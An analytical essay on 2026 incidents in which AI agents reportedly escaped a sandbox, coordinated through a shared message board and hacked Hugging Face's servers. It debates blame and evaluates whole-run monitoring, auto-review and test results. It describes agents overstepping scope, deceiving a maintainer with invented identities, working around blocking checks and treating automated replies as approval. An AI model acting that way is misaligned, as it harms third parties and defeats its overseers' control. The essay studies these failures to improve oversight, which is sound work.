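Andrew Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency for consumer protection and competition. At a Reuters event in Austin on 25 September 2026, covered by the broadcaster CNA, he said he would resist describing agents as things that "break loose" with "wills and desires of their own". He said that when somebody tells a tool to do something and the tool does it, we don't ask what to do about the tool. He suggested that the developers who instruct agents would be liable for the harm the agents cause.

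Heidy Khlaaf, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, is now at the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of AI companies. She says the incident is really about OpenAI "sidelining very basic engineering practices" that would have prevented it. In her view, talk of autonomy is convenient for OpenAI because it excuses the company and makes its products look "extremely powerful and unstoppable".

The economist Christian Catalini argues that people should examine the AI companies' incentives rather than what the agents wanted, because the companies are in a race and security slows them down. "The model did not want to escape," he wrote in a post that Gizmodo's *Podcaster's Viral Post About the Hugging Face Hack Sparks Debate* quotes. The neuroscientist Anil Seth agrees that talk of what the agents wanted distracts from lax sandboxing. He also worries that people will come to believe the agents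 are conscious and deserve legal rights.

The mathematician Ann Dooms, writing for her university, VUB in Brussels, explains the agents' behaviour without attributing desires to them. Reinforcement learning pushes a model towards whatever a scoring formula rewards. Developers can check each action, which takes more resources, or look mostly at the result, which hides side effects. If the formula scores only the result, a model that breaks the rules to reach it gets the same reward as one that obeys them. Dooms concludes that the agents had no malicious intentions and were operating within an inadequate scoring system. She thinks that anthropomorphism shields OpenAI's blunders from scrutiny and even wins the company admiration.

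This matches what OpenAI found in its own training runs, where an agent got a high reward for copying a program it was supposed to recreate. But explaining how the agents came to look for forbidden routes doesn't show that they weren't looking for them.

Critics say that agent language gets the facts wrong and that it helps companies avoid blame. Either complaint could be true without the other.

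### Whether the agents did as they were told

To support his position, Ferguson said that companies have sometimes described their systems as acting beyond human control, but that later reviews of the audit trails, the records of what a system did, showed that the systems were carrying out instructions.

The review by Wijk and colleagues, however, found that OpenAI had told its agents to solve a hacking test, but nobody had told them to contact one another, go on the internet or enter Hugging Face's servers. Many of the agents wrote that the attack was outside their task before they joined it. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, has said the model knew that it should not attack Hugging Face and that it was breaking the rules, according to Enikos' *Η Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη αρχίζει να ξεφεύγει από τον ανθρώπινο έλεγχο*, a Greek summary of a *New York Times* article. The word "knew" is debatable,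 but agents that described the attack as outside their task were not following an instruction to carry it out.

The writer and computer scientist Cal Newport makes a better version of Ferguson's claim. In *Did OpenAI’s New Model Go Rogue?*, he points out that getting round internet restrictions and hacking into servers are "exactly the kinds of things" these systems are designed to do. The hacking happened after OpenAI built a test of hacking and switched off the safeguards.

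That is true of the skill but not of the target. A candidate in a locksmith's exam who can't open the lock on her bench might slip out, pick the lock of the examiner's office and read the marking scheme. She would have used exactly the skill the exam was meant to test, but nobody would say she did as she was told.

Newport's point also doesn't cover agents whose work had nothing to do with hacking. Enikos describes a group of OpenAI agents whose job was to look up things like demographic and economic figures. In May they got into an abandoned German-language wiki about programming, and they soon looked for ways to see test questions before receiving them. Sydney Von Arx, the researcher who described the case, suspects there are others like it.

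*‘Going rogue’* (Ahmed, 2026) quotes Seth telling the BBC that in "the Anthropic case" the agents had only done what people told them to. That may be right about the case he meant, but the column also describes a case that doesn't fit his account. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found that an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos model had tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. The agent invented online identities and used them to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused the code anyway. The institute said this sort of autonomy and deception had appeared "without specific prompting".

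Ferguson is still right about much of this. The goal came from OpenAI, and the agents never replaced it with one of their own. They attacked Hugging Face in pursuit of that goal, not out of a grudge against the company. But the records don't support the claim that they were obeying an instruction to attack it.

The difference matters to Ferguson's conclusion. If the agents had been obeying orders, then OpenAI ordered a break-in, which would put it in the same position as the spies who used Claude. Hardly anyone believes that. OpenAI's fault was to set persistent agents to work inside containment it had reason to distrust. A rule that makes developers liable because they gave the instruction would therefore not cover OpenAI, which never told the agents to break in. Ferguson would do better to say that a developer is responsible for what its agents do in pursuing the goal it set, whether or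 not it told them to do it.

In a later essay, *Has AI Gone Rogue?*, Newport comes close to this view. He suggests that letting these agents run for days with hacking tools is like strapping a weedwhacker to your dog in the hope that it will tidy the garden. If the dog jumps the fence and damages the neighbours' cars, you admit that dogs are unpredictable and that it was dumb to attach something dangerous to one, rather than lament that the dog has gone rogue.

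Newport's comparison to a dog with a weedwhacker is hard to improve on as an account of who is to blame. But it also gives up the tool view of risk, because a weedwhacker stays where you drop it unless something like a dog carries it off. Anyone who accepts the comparison should check the fence, and check it again after the dog has got out once. If anything, the comparison is too mild, because an agent that finds a gap can leave a note about it for many other agents, and a dog can't.

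### The case for agent language

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote the essay that provoked Catalini and Seth. It was supposed to be a plain-English account of the attack. Patel told the story as the rise and fall of three "civilizations" of agents, and he called two of the leading agents Philip and Alexander.

He answered his critics in an addendum, which Gizmodo quotes. He said he would happily call an alien species a civilisation if it had set up a secret channel, organised itself into hierarchies and pursued shared schemes. He saw no point in avoiding the language of intention and motivation "when a behavior is impossible to make sense of without these concepts".

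There is a serious argument in this that doesn't depend on what the agents feel. People who play against a chess program find it useful to think that the program wants to protect its queen, though they don't suppose that it loves the queen. A description of the program's electrical states would be more literal but useless to them, whereas thinking about what the program wants helps them predict its next move. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this way of predicting things the *intentional stance*.

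Thinking of the agents as trying to get out would have been useful at OpenAI in early July. Staff fixed the flaw they knew about, but someone who thought of the agents that way would also have asked where the agents would try next.

Whether a word helps people predict what the agents will do is also a fair test of whether it goes too far. "Looking for a way out" passes because it would have led people to correct expectations. "Sacrifice" does worse because it suggests an agent giving up something it valued, but many of the volunteers thought they had little to lose. "Civilization" and the Macedonian kings suggest dynasties, ambition and grandeur, none of which helps anyone predict what a software agent will do. Seth's worry about consciousness is a reasonable reaction to those words, but it is less convincing as an objection to "plan" or "search", which engineers have long used about programs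 that nobody thought were conscious.

Ajeya Cotra, another of the three outside investigators, thinks the motives deserve more attention than they got. Writing on her own behalf, she said the agents had pressured one another into taking risks in a very human way. Six months earlier, researchers knew about cheating in which a single agent might edit a test so that it passed. Compared with that, she felt the attack was more than halfway to a full AI takeover.

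Many readers took this as a prediction of a takeover within six months. She clarified that she expects agents to be *capable*, within that time, of keeping a hidden operation running inside an AI company. A takeover would need several more steps. The hidden agents would have to disable the systems meant to catch them, recruit newer and better models, and gradually gain control of the company's work, while people went on supplying them with computers. July's events are evidence for the first step at most, and "more than half of the way" is an impression, since nobody can measure the distance. Still, describing the systems as agents makes it possible to ask how far along they are and whether they will get better at hiding, which no one would ask about a faulty drill.

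Häggström, a mathematician who writes about AI risk, argues that "it didn't go rogue" should not reassure anyone. He accepts Buckley's facts, including that the models kept the objective OpenAI gave them. But he points to a well-known thought experiment in which an AI whose job is to make as many paperclips as possible destroys everything people care about in order to make more. That AI also keeps its objective, and it is dangerous *because* it does. If it counts as "not rogue" too, then the fact that OpenAI's models were only pursuing the goal they were given is no reason to relax. The argument doesn't address how likely such a disaster is.

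*A big week for AI denialism*, from the newsletter Platformer, responds to the critics most directly. When its columnist, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, posted on social media about the notes that OpenAI's agents had left, one person replied that it was a category error to see intent in the system and that "the only intent comes from the prompt". The columnist grants that talk of a model's values can absolve the people who built it. But he thinks that companies are responsible for their models and do not fully control them, and that the attack demonstrates both.

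Several critics of the word "rogue" more or less agree with him about the danger. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) calls the word an unhelpful anthropomorphism that is good for clickbait, but its headline also reports that researchers are increasingly concerned. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* sees little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition, but also says that they violated instructions, hacked into outside databases and covered up cheating. These claims are consistent in its view, because software can do terrible damage without being autonomous.

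A few also reject the words "cheating" and "hacking". Higgins (2026), in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, says later research showed that the agents were doing neither, but were following a logical pathway to an outside server because OpenAI hadn't restricted them properly. However, the agents used other people's credentials to run commands on Hugging Face's machines, which is hacking by any useful definition, even if the pathway was logical and the restrictions were inadequate.

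### Whether a scheming agent makes its maker less responsible

Khlaaf and Catalini assume that the more agency people see in the machine, the less blame remains for the company. As a claim about who *deserves* blame, this holds only if the total amount of blame is fixed.

Blaming one party usually doesn't reduce another's blame. Suppose a nightclub owner chains the fire exit shut, and an arsonist sets the place on fire. Both are to blame for the deaths, and the arsonist's wickedness doesn't lessen the owner's guilt. If the police later found a second arsonist, the owner's guilt would not change.

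Compensation is a fixed sum, which courts often divide into shares that add up to 100%. But they divide it among people and organisations that can pay. AI agents can't pay, so OpenAI's agents owe none of it, however cunning they were.

Another party's choices do sometimes excuse someone. We don't usually blame parents for a crime their grown-up son commits, because by then they couldn't have foreseen or prevented it. OpenAI doesn't have that excuse, because the agents had already got round their confinement in May and June, and staff had seen them do it.

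A frank description of what the agents did can make their maker look worse. "The isolated environment contained vulnerabilities" sounds like bad luck, since all software has some, while "the agents broke out, and the company patched one hole and started them again" sounds like negligence. The most damaging fact about the restart is that the agents had been trying to get out, and anyone who refuses on principle to say so has to leave that fact out.

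Khlaaf's argument about the word "unstoppable" is stronger. If nothing could have contained these agents, OpenAI would have a real excuse for the break-out, though it would then have to explain why it ran the test. But whether the agents were unstoppable depends on how capable they were, which is a separate question from whether they had aims. Something can have aims and still be contained, as a mouse can be kept in a box.

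### Whether the language moves blame in people's minds

People might still blame the wrong party, even without a logical reason to. Ahmed thinks that if the public believes agents are autonomous, human responsibility "dissipates". He quotes Kate Crawford, a professor at the University of Southern California, who calls this "accountability laundering" and describes a shell game in which the designer, the deployer, the business customer and the user can each say that nobody knows yet who is responsible. In the remarks Ahmed quotes, neither Crawford nor Seth offers experimental evidence that words like "rogue" have this effect.

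At least one experiment is relevant, although it is about art. In 2018 a portrait that a group of artists had made with AI sold at the auction house Christie's for more than $430,000, and people argued over who deserved the credit. Epstein and colleagues, in *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* (2020), first found that people differ in how humanlike they think AI is, and that these differences correlate with their views about who deserves credit and responsibility. They then described the AI as a tool to some participants and as an agent to others.

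Describing the system as an agent led people to assign less responsibility to the artist who had used it, which is the kind of effect Seth and Ahmed fear. But it also led them to assign more responsibility to the technologist behind the system.

If that result carried over to accidents, describing AI systems as agents would protect users more than developers, which would help PocketOS but hurt Cursor and Anthropic. There is reason to doubt that it carries over fully, because deciding whom to admire for a painting is different from deciding whom to punish for a break-in. And in the Hugging Face case, the user and the developer were the same company. Still, the experiment is evidence against the idea that humanlike language reduces the blame on every human involved.

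The public reaction to the 2026 incidents doesn't fit that idea very well either. The word "rogue" was common, and OpenAI still got plenty of blame. The title of PBS's *Artificial intelligence agents going rogue fuel calls for regulation* uses the word and also reports that people wanted governments to regulate the companies. Nobody knows whether those people would have been angrier with OpenAI if the headlines had said "security failure".

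### How OpenAI talks about its models

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, does not use agent language consistently, which weakens the claim that such language is a way of dodging blame. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, published the day after OpenAI announced its model GPT-6 Astra, the interviewer noted that the company was presenting AI as a tool and asked whether this was marketing. Brockman connected it to a belief that human judgement, oversight and control must last for ever. He said the company was "very thoughtful about" whether to talk about AI like a person or like a tool.

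When the conversation turned to Hugging Face, Brockman made the AI sound less like a tool. He said it "was able to do very creative things in order to get out".

Brockman had already said, while discussing AI in general, that "you're responsible for what happens at your company". His example was a chip that OpenAI had designed with help from its own model. A month before a deadline, the engineers let the model keep improving the design and put off studying its changes, because they had other ways to verify that the design was correct. He thinks this sort of trust is fine with enough checks, as long as a person still feels accountable for the result.

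Brockman was less direct about the attack itself. The interviewer said that OpenAI had been talking about the risk from hacking models since February but had never used one to test its own sandbox. Brockman replied that OpenAI did have a sandbox, that defenders in general had lost time, and that earlier models would have found fewer flaws. He added that OpenAI had foreseen such models early in the year and that some of its best engineers had then built a sandbox as secure as cloud computing allows.

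He meant this as evidence of foresight, and it is, but it is awkward for him because it shows that months before some models broke out, the company already expected that models could escape an ordinary sandbox. He didn't say whether the July test ran inside the new sandbox. If it did, the company's best effort still had a route to the internet through a shared package server. If it didn't, OpenAI had a safer place to run the test and didn't use it.

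The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control* reports that OpenAI has also called the incident a "warning shot" both for itself and "for the world". OpenAI admits its own problem by including itself, but adding "for the world" makes the problem sound like everybody's, which is a subtler way to reduce the company's responsibility than saying that the agents did it. However, the company's technical report describes its agents' schemes in detail and still concedes that staff could have responded faster to early signals.

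### Control as a job for people and institutions

*AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, presents the most developed version of the idea that AI is a tool. The Knight First Amendment Institute published it in April 2025. By "normal", Narayanan and Kapoor mean that AI isn't a separate species and that people will shape what happens with it, as they did with earlier technologies. A normal technology can still be important, and they count electricity and the internet as normal.

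They call AI "a tool that we can and should remain in control of". They mean this as a description of AI now, a prediction about the foreseeable future and advice about how to treat it. They expect the large effects on society to take decades, because a new method has to become a product before firms and people can change their habits to use it. As AI improves, they expect more and more of people's work to consist of controlling it, and they think staying in control will require neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs.

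This is a more careful position than "it's just a tool". They accept that an individual user may be better off thinking of a system as an intern or a tutor. Their claim is about where control lies in a society, and it could still be true if some tools turn out to plan their own way out of a sandbox.

In September 2026, AI as Normal Technology's *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* tested that view against the year's incidents. It argues that AI companies should be liable for what their agents do and that lawmakers should make this clear. It also describes two groups that talk past each other. People in AI safety see a failure of *alignment*, meaning that training left the model inclined to do harmful things. People in cybersecurity see a failure of *control*, meaning the limits placed around a model from outside, because the company skipped basic precautions.

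Kapoor and Narayanan mostly side with the second camp. They say known methods of control would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, and so would existing norms for running an organisation. But they don't accept that this is merely old-fashioned computer security, because agents will get better at escaping and control has to improve too. They want more research on control, usable products based on what researchers already know, and changes inside companies so that people there use them. They would put additional money into this work rather than into alignment.

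They list what they got wrong. They had concentrated on AI that companies release to the public and given too little attention to what might happen during development and testing. They had underestimated how quickly AI could improve at particular things, such as hacking, while remaining poor at others. And they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions.

The last of these is the most serious problem for Kapoor and Narayanan's theory. The theory leaves control to people and institutions, so it needs institutions to do their part, and one of the best-funded AI companies in the world didn't. Kapoor and Narayanan can answer that this is why companies need liability and outside standards, but that answer defends their advice better than their prediction.

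Kapoor and Narayanan have also shifted on the technical question. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens called it deeply wrong to think that controlling AI needs no technical breakthroughs. Kapoor and Narayanan now say that control "is not a solved problem" and requires serious investment in research. This brings them closer to oliviahelens, though they haven't quite conceded that breakthroughs are needed.

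Kapoor and Narayanan disagree most sharply with Cotra about what these events predict. They take some comfort that the public found out about the agents' misbehavior, and companies faced a fierce reaction, while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and "incompetent at hiding their traces". They think that if AI goes on like this, society will get warnings early enough to act on them. Cotra suspects that the next group of agents may hide better, and that these events could be the last warning this clear.

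"Incompetent" may be the wrong word, because the agents mostly weren't trying to hide from people. We can therefore learn little from their record about how well they would hide if they tried. Even though they made little effort to hide, OpenAI didn't connect them to the attack until a week after it ended.

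## Checking single actions and checking whole runs

On 20 July 2026, the day OpenAI traced the attack on Hugging Face to its own agents, it published *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), a post about earlier trouble with a model that some of its staff had been using. The model was built to work on one problem for very long periods, and that spring it had disproved a conjecture in mathematics. It had also done things that none of OpenAI's tests had picked up, and the company withdrew access to it.

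In one incident, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and it found a real improvement. Its instructions were to report results only on Slack, a workplace chat service, but the contest's instructions said to post them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then posted on GitHub. Earlier models had given up at that point. OpenAI quickly withdrew the post, but other contestants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cite it.

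In another incident, the model tried to recover private solutions that other systems had submitted to the problem it was working on. When an automatic check blocked the attempt, the model looked for a way to continue that the check wouldn't recognise, and told the user it was doing so. OpenAI concluded that each step in a run can look acceptable while the sequence leads to something nobody would have approved. Besides asking whether an action is allowed, OpenAI now wants to ask "what outcome is this sequence of actions working toward?"

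Before restoring limited access, OpenAI turned the incidents into new tests and trained the model to remember its instructions better, because its models tended to lose track of them in long runs. It also added a monitor that checks the sequence of actions as it grows. If the model seems to be getting around a limit, the monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. This is *whole-run monitoring*, which means reviewing a sequence of steps, or the actions of several agents, as a whole.

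OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. That judgement is generous for some of the misses. In one, the model tried without good reason to access other employees' machines. In another, it issued a command to kill every process it had permission to kill, which did no harm because it timed out. OpenAI didn't report what share the safeguards caught, and a replayed model doesn't always repeat what it did the first time.

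According to OpenAI's dates, this monitor was in use before the attack on Hugging Face. But OpenAI concedes in its technical report on the attack that it had focused such monitoring of whole runs on staff who used its models for coding, and had applied it less to research work such as the hacking test. Meanwhile, agents in the research work were leaving each other notes.

### Three harmless steps

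The guard on a circular saw protects the user from one cut at a time. That is enough because earlier cuts don't make later ones more dangerous. A single-action guardrail on an AI agent provides the same kind of protection, and it suits anyone who holds the tool view of risk.

Suppose a small firm uses an agent for office work. The agent reads the customer list to prepare invoices, compresses old files to save disk space, and sends brochure files to an outside print shop. The firm wants all of this done. But if the agent reads the customer list, compresses it and sends it to a stranger, it has leaked the customers' data.

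A guardrail that checks only what kind of step is being taken must either always allow that kind or always block it. If it allows all three kinds, it also allows them in the harmful order. If it blocks any one of them, it prevents the harmful sequence, but the firm loses what that step provides, whether invoices, disk space or brochures.

The firm could improve the last check by having it open every outgoing file and look for customers' names, although compression can make a file harder to inspect. The firm could also put a label on the customer list that stays with every copy. But the label records where the file came from, so a check that reads it relies on information about earlier steps. In practice, a firm chooses how much of a run's history to give a check, and many checks use more than one step but less than the whole run.

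Seeing the whole run isn't always enough either. If the firm pays another company to post its catalogues, that company needs the customer list, and the same three steps are ordinary work. The reviewer also has to know what the user asked for and whether they were entitled to ask for it.

The work can also be split across several runs. If one agent reads the list, another compresses it and a third sends it, each run looks harmless from beginning to end. The operators of the 2025 spying campaign divided work among sessions of Claude so that its purpose was hard to see. Agents that find a way to communicate can divide work without human help.

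Some harm happens in one step. The agent at PocketOS deleted a live database with a single command, and a reviewer who read the run afterwards would have been too late to prevent it. Railway's later fix, a 48-hour delay on deletions, applies to one kind of action and works without checking what the agent did earlier. Whole-run monitoring is therefore a poor substitute for single-action guardrails where an action is destructive and hard to undo.

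### Accidents without a broken part

Safety engineers had noticed much earlier that harmless parts can add up to a harmful whole. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, argues in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that safety is a property of a whole system, so inspecting the parts one by one can't establish it. One of her examples is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999. Investigators thought the most likely cause was that the landing legs produced a brief false signal as they unfolded, which the software processed as a touchdown, switching off the engines while the craft was still in the air. Engineers expected such signals, and the software did what its specification required, but the designers had failed to consider the two together.

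The sociologist Charles Perrow was more pessimistic. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he studied disasters such as the one at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a valve stuck open while a light in the control room suggested that it had closed. He thought serious accidents were inevitable in systems whose parts interact in ways operators can't foresee and in which one event leads to the next too quickly for anyone to step in. Extra safety devices may not help, because they add more parts that can interact.

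The message board at OpenAI fits Leveson's account well. The agents used the login details they had for installing software to leave their notes, and OpenAI says they didn't need to exploit any flaw to do this. Storing a file in a file store is a very ordinary action. The later break-ins fit the account less well because they relied on faults in Artifactory and in Hugging Face's software.

Perrow's account fits only in part. The parts interacted in ways that OpenAI's staff didn't foresee, but staff had time to respond. About two months passed between the first note and the attack, and staff had noticed the agents' messages in May and again in June. This makes the attack look less inevitable than Perrow's disasters. His warning about extra devices still applies to OpenAI's plan of overlapping controls, since the agents got out through a service meant to keep them off the internet.

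Neither writer had to deal with parts that, unlike a valve at Three Mile Island, can look for dangerous combinations by trying different actions. An engineer can reasonably treat a failure that needs five unlikely coincidences as too rare to worry about, but an agent that keeps trying can cause some of those coincidences itself. OpenAI accepts this point, warning that agents can combine weaknesses, passwords and permissions into routes that nobody sees when assessing each weakness by itself.

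### One way out for 1,200 agents

Having many agents makes the problem worse, and some invented numbers show why. Suppose a company runs 1,200 agents that can't communicate, and each independently has a 0.1% chance of finding a way out of its sandbox. On average, 1.2 agents will find one, because 1,200 × 0.001 = 1.2. The chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.999^1,200 ≈ 0.70,

or about 70%. So the company should expect an escape, but probably by only a handful of agents at most.

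Now suppose that the agents share whatever they find. The chance that at least one finds a way out is still 70%, but if one does, all 1,200 have it. The average number of agents with a way out rises from 1.2 to about 840, although no agent has become cleverer or worse behaved. A company that tested its agents one at a time would measure a 0.1% chance in both cases and miss the difference.

The 1,200 is roughly the number of agents that Wijk and colleagues found using OpenAI's message board, but the 0.1% is made up. The result also depends heavily on the assumption of independence, and copies of one model tend to have the same ideas and blind spots. If all 1,200 agents always succeeded or failed together, the chance of any escape would be 0.1%, not 70%. Real agents are presumably somewhere between these extremes. The agents at OpenAI had different tasks and budgets, and on 9 July two of them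 separately took full control of the virtual machines around their sandboxes, so useful discoveries weren't confined to a single agent.

Sharing can also help the defender. Suppose a monitor has only a 1% chance of noticing anything odd about each agent that uses a message board. With 1,200 agents on the board, it is almost certain to notice at least one, if its chances of catching different agents are independent. The company can then investigate the board and find the other agents, an opportunity that OpenAI had but missed.

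### How often agents overstep

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has produced some of the best measurements of agents going beyond their instructions, including one it made by accident. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives details of the case in which an agent invented identities and pressured the maintainer of an open-source project. AISI was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for testing hacking skills, and ran seven models on them a total of 122 times. The agents had live internet access so that they could download software, and AISI had switched off the models' filters against hacking.

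AISI counted 19 unauthorised actions by agents against real people or organisations, spread across 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Most of the 19 actions were part of one sustained effort by one agent, so there were fewer than 19 separate incidents.

That effort shows how ordinary steps can add up to harm. People routinely open accounts on GitHub, propose changes to code and comment on other people's proposals. A guardrail that checked each action separately would have found little to flag except the malicious code itself. Together, the actions were an attempt to trick a stranger into accepting that code. The agents also used GitHub in place of a message board, which they didn't have. One left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused the accounts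 it had left behind.

AISI had no monitor designed to watch the test as it ran. Its general security monitoring raised the alarm on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, when it detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. AISI stopped everything within an hour and found no resulting harm.

The conditions weren't typical. Some agents had a faulty prompt that led them to think the task couldn't be solved within its limits, though in other runs agents overstepped even with correct instructions. According to OpenAI, the prompt specified which networks were in scope but not how agents could use the open internet. AISI also can't be sure when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people.

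AISI ran its next test in a simulation. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 never carried out a full supply-chain attack, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs and the newer GPT-6 Astra in 29.2%. A supply-chain attack plants malicious code in software that others rely on. The targets were outside the scope of the task, and the hacking filters were again off. Astra still occasionally completed an attack when AISI rewrote the instructions to specify that only the listed, local systems were in scope.

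Astra often asked for permission first, which the older models never did. It received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated this as approval, even after noting in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. Requiring an agent to ask before each risky action does little good if nobody is there to answer. AISI's main reservation is that Astra may have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation.

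OpenAI got the opposite result in a test it built after the Hugging Face attack. It gave models difficult or impossible tasks and recorded whether they went beyond the targets they had permission to attack. Without the safeguards that OpenAI uses in its products, Sol did so in 48% of cases and Astra in none. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that in another simulation, of 54,218 tasks, Astra set off 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and Sol 73, although Astra searched for credentials more often.

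An earlier AISI study adds another figure for Sol. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that Sol tried to cheat in 12.6% of runs on AISI's hacking tests, where cheating meant any action that was out of scope or explicitly forbidden. Sol's score therefore depends heavily on who is testing it and for what:

| Test | What counted | GPT-5.6 Sol | Other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating on hacking tests (Axios) | Any attempt at an out-of-scope or forbidden action | 12.6% of runs | Mythos Preview 7.8% |
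| Open-internet runs (AISI) | Unsanctioned action against real people or organisations | 1 of 35 runs | Mythos 5: 9 of 43 runs |
| Simulated supply chain (Help Net Security) | A completed attack on out-of-scope software | 6.3% of runs | Astra 29.2%, GPT-5.5 none |
| Hard or impossible tasks (OpenAI) | Going beyond the permitted targets | 48% of cases | Astra 0% |

Both results for Astra could be right. OpenAI knew about the Hugging Face attack when it prepared Astra for release, and may have trained it well against that kind of failure without preventing others. AISI says that testers also have to look for failures that no earlier model has shown, and that nobody yet knows how to do this fully. Until someone does, a score of 0% on one test is a weak reason to stop monitoring agents.

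METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* collects cases rather than measuring a rate. It lists 44 incidents in which an agent took steps clearly against its user's intentions, and scores each for *overreach* (how far the agent knowingly went beyond its scope) and *deception* (what it did to avoid detection or hide evidence). Both were present in 25 incidents, and in five the agent did something that could have fooled the user even on a closer look.

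No agent in the 44 incidents effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its records. METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught all 44, if someone had applied it. This is encouraging for whole-run monitoring, but the sample is bound to favour that conclusion because it can't include incidents that nobody caught. METR says it can't rule out much more severe cases that companies missed or kept to themselves. False entries later found in some transcripts from the Hugging Face attack also suggest that the records won't always be so reliable.

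The list can't show how common such incidents are or which company's models are worst. METR chose 18 incidents from its own tests as the most interesting of more than 100 successful cheats. Another 21 came from Anthropic's published reports on its models and three from an OpenAI post, a difference that probably reflects how much each company publishes. Two came anonymously from companies. METR also used Claude Opus 4.7 to place incidents within the severity levels, and seven were Opus 4.7's own. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers lead or review the investigation of the worst ones. That would also produce a better sample.

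### Whether existing safeguards would have been enough

In both the AISI tests and the Hugging Face attack, the testers had removed safeguards that customers' agents normally have. Perhaps those safeguards are all that agents need, and the case for watching whole runs rests on tests that removed them. OpenAI offers two pieces of evidence for this view.

After the attack, OpenAI measured how often a model attacks computer systems outside its task while taking ExploitGym, the same hacking test. Running the model inside the software OpenAI uses for its products, with its usual standing instructions, could reduce the rate more than 100-fold. OpenAI also gave records of the attack to its automatic reviewer, a separate model that approves or blocks risky actions. The reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run OpenAI tested.

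In the invented example of 1,200 agents, a 100-fold reduction would cut the chance of any escape from 70% to about 1.2%, without any monitoring. The reduction would still be worthwhile, even though a company that then ran 100 times as many agents would again face a 70% chance.

OpenAI calls these experiments preliminary, and it ran them itself after learning what had gone wrong. It says the rate "can" drop this far, which may describe its best result. It attributes the reduction to the software and instructions used for ChatGPT in one passage, and to those used for Codex, its coding agent, in another. OpenAI also doesn't say whether the agents in the new test could find messages from others. If they couldn't, the test left out much of what made the July agents dangerous. AISI's experience with Astra is another reason for caution, since clearer instructions made out-of-scope attacks occasional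 but didn't end them.

The automatic reviewer is harder to classify because it judges one action at a time but uses part of the session's history. OpenAI's guide for Codex users, *Auto-review*, explains that the reviewer decides whether a particular action should go ahead. It gets a shortened record of the session, including the user's messages and the relevant earlier actions and their results, but not the agent's private reasoning. If it judged each action without this context and still caught most of the attack, that would be strong evidence against the need to watch whole runs.

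It also runs only when an agent asks to do something that its sandbox doesn't already allow. OpenAI's sandboxes allowed agents to use Artifactory, so a reviewer working under these rules would not have looked at the first notes on the message board. The guide describes no way for a reviewer of one session to compare it with another.

In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) warn that nobody should treat their reviewer as protection against a scheming model, which might make a harmful request look benign or do its damage inside the sandbox. Their test results are otherwise encouraging. The reviewer blocked 90.3% of invented cases in which an agent went too far on its own initiative, and it rejected at least one action in 96.1% of a set of difficult harmful runs.

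That last figure points to a weakness in the argument from harmless steps. A guardrail may need to catch only one step to stop a harmful run, because the run needs all its steps to succeed. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face counted roughly 17,600 automated actions in the attack on its systems. Many of these were plainly wrong by themselves, such as using a stranger's password to run commands on a company's servers. A good single-action guardrail would have had thousands of chances to block one. The customer-list example contains no such step, but most incidents on record do.

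But blocking one action stops a run only if the agent then gives up, and the incidents that led OpenAI to pause its long-running model began when the model met a barrier and kept going. OpenAI seems to have designed the reviewer with this in mind. The software halts the agent after three refusals in a row, or ten among the last 50 reviews in the same turn. Although each refusal concerns a single action, counting them is a simple form of whole-run monitoring.

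OpenAI also says that the whole-run monitoring system it has since installed, which reads agents' chains of thought as well as their actions, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is plausible, because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But an alert only helps if staff act on it, and on 27 June OpenAI's staff received one and let the run continue. Under the new policy, staff are supposed to pause the activity if they can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. Had this rule been in force in June, staff would have needed a reason to let the agents continue.

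### False alarms, delay and privacy

A rule like this wastes a lot of time if most alarms are false, and most will be false when harm is rare. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a company monitors 10,000 runs, of which ten are harmful. Its monitor catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It raises nine real alarms and about 100 false ones, so roughly 11 in 12 are false. Staff who have cleared 50 false alarms in a row may not check the next one carefully. OpenAI says it made the first version of its monitor deliberately conservative and has been adjusting it to interrupt less often.

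Too many interruptions can also leave people with less protection. Before the automatic reviewer was introduced, Codex users could approve each risky action themselves or give the agent full access to their machines. Trębacz and colleagues found that some users got tired of approving actions and turned the restrictions off, while others approved actions they didn't understand. A sizeable minority of users inside OpenAI had allowed every command beginning with "python", which covers almost anything a programmer might want to do, including actions the user wouldn't want the agent to take.

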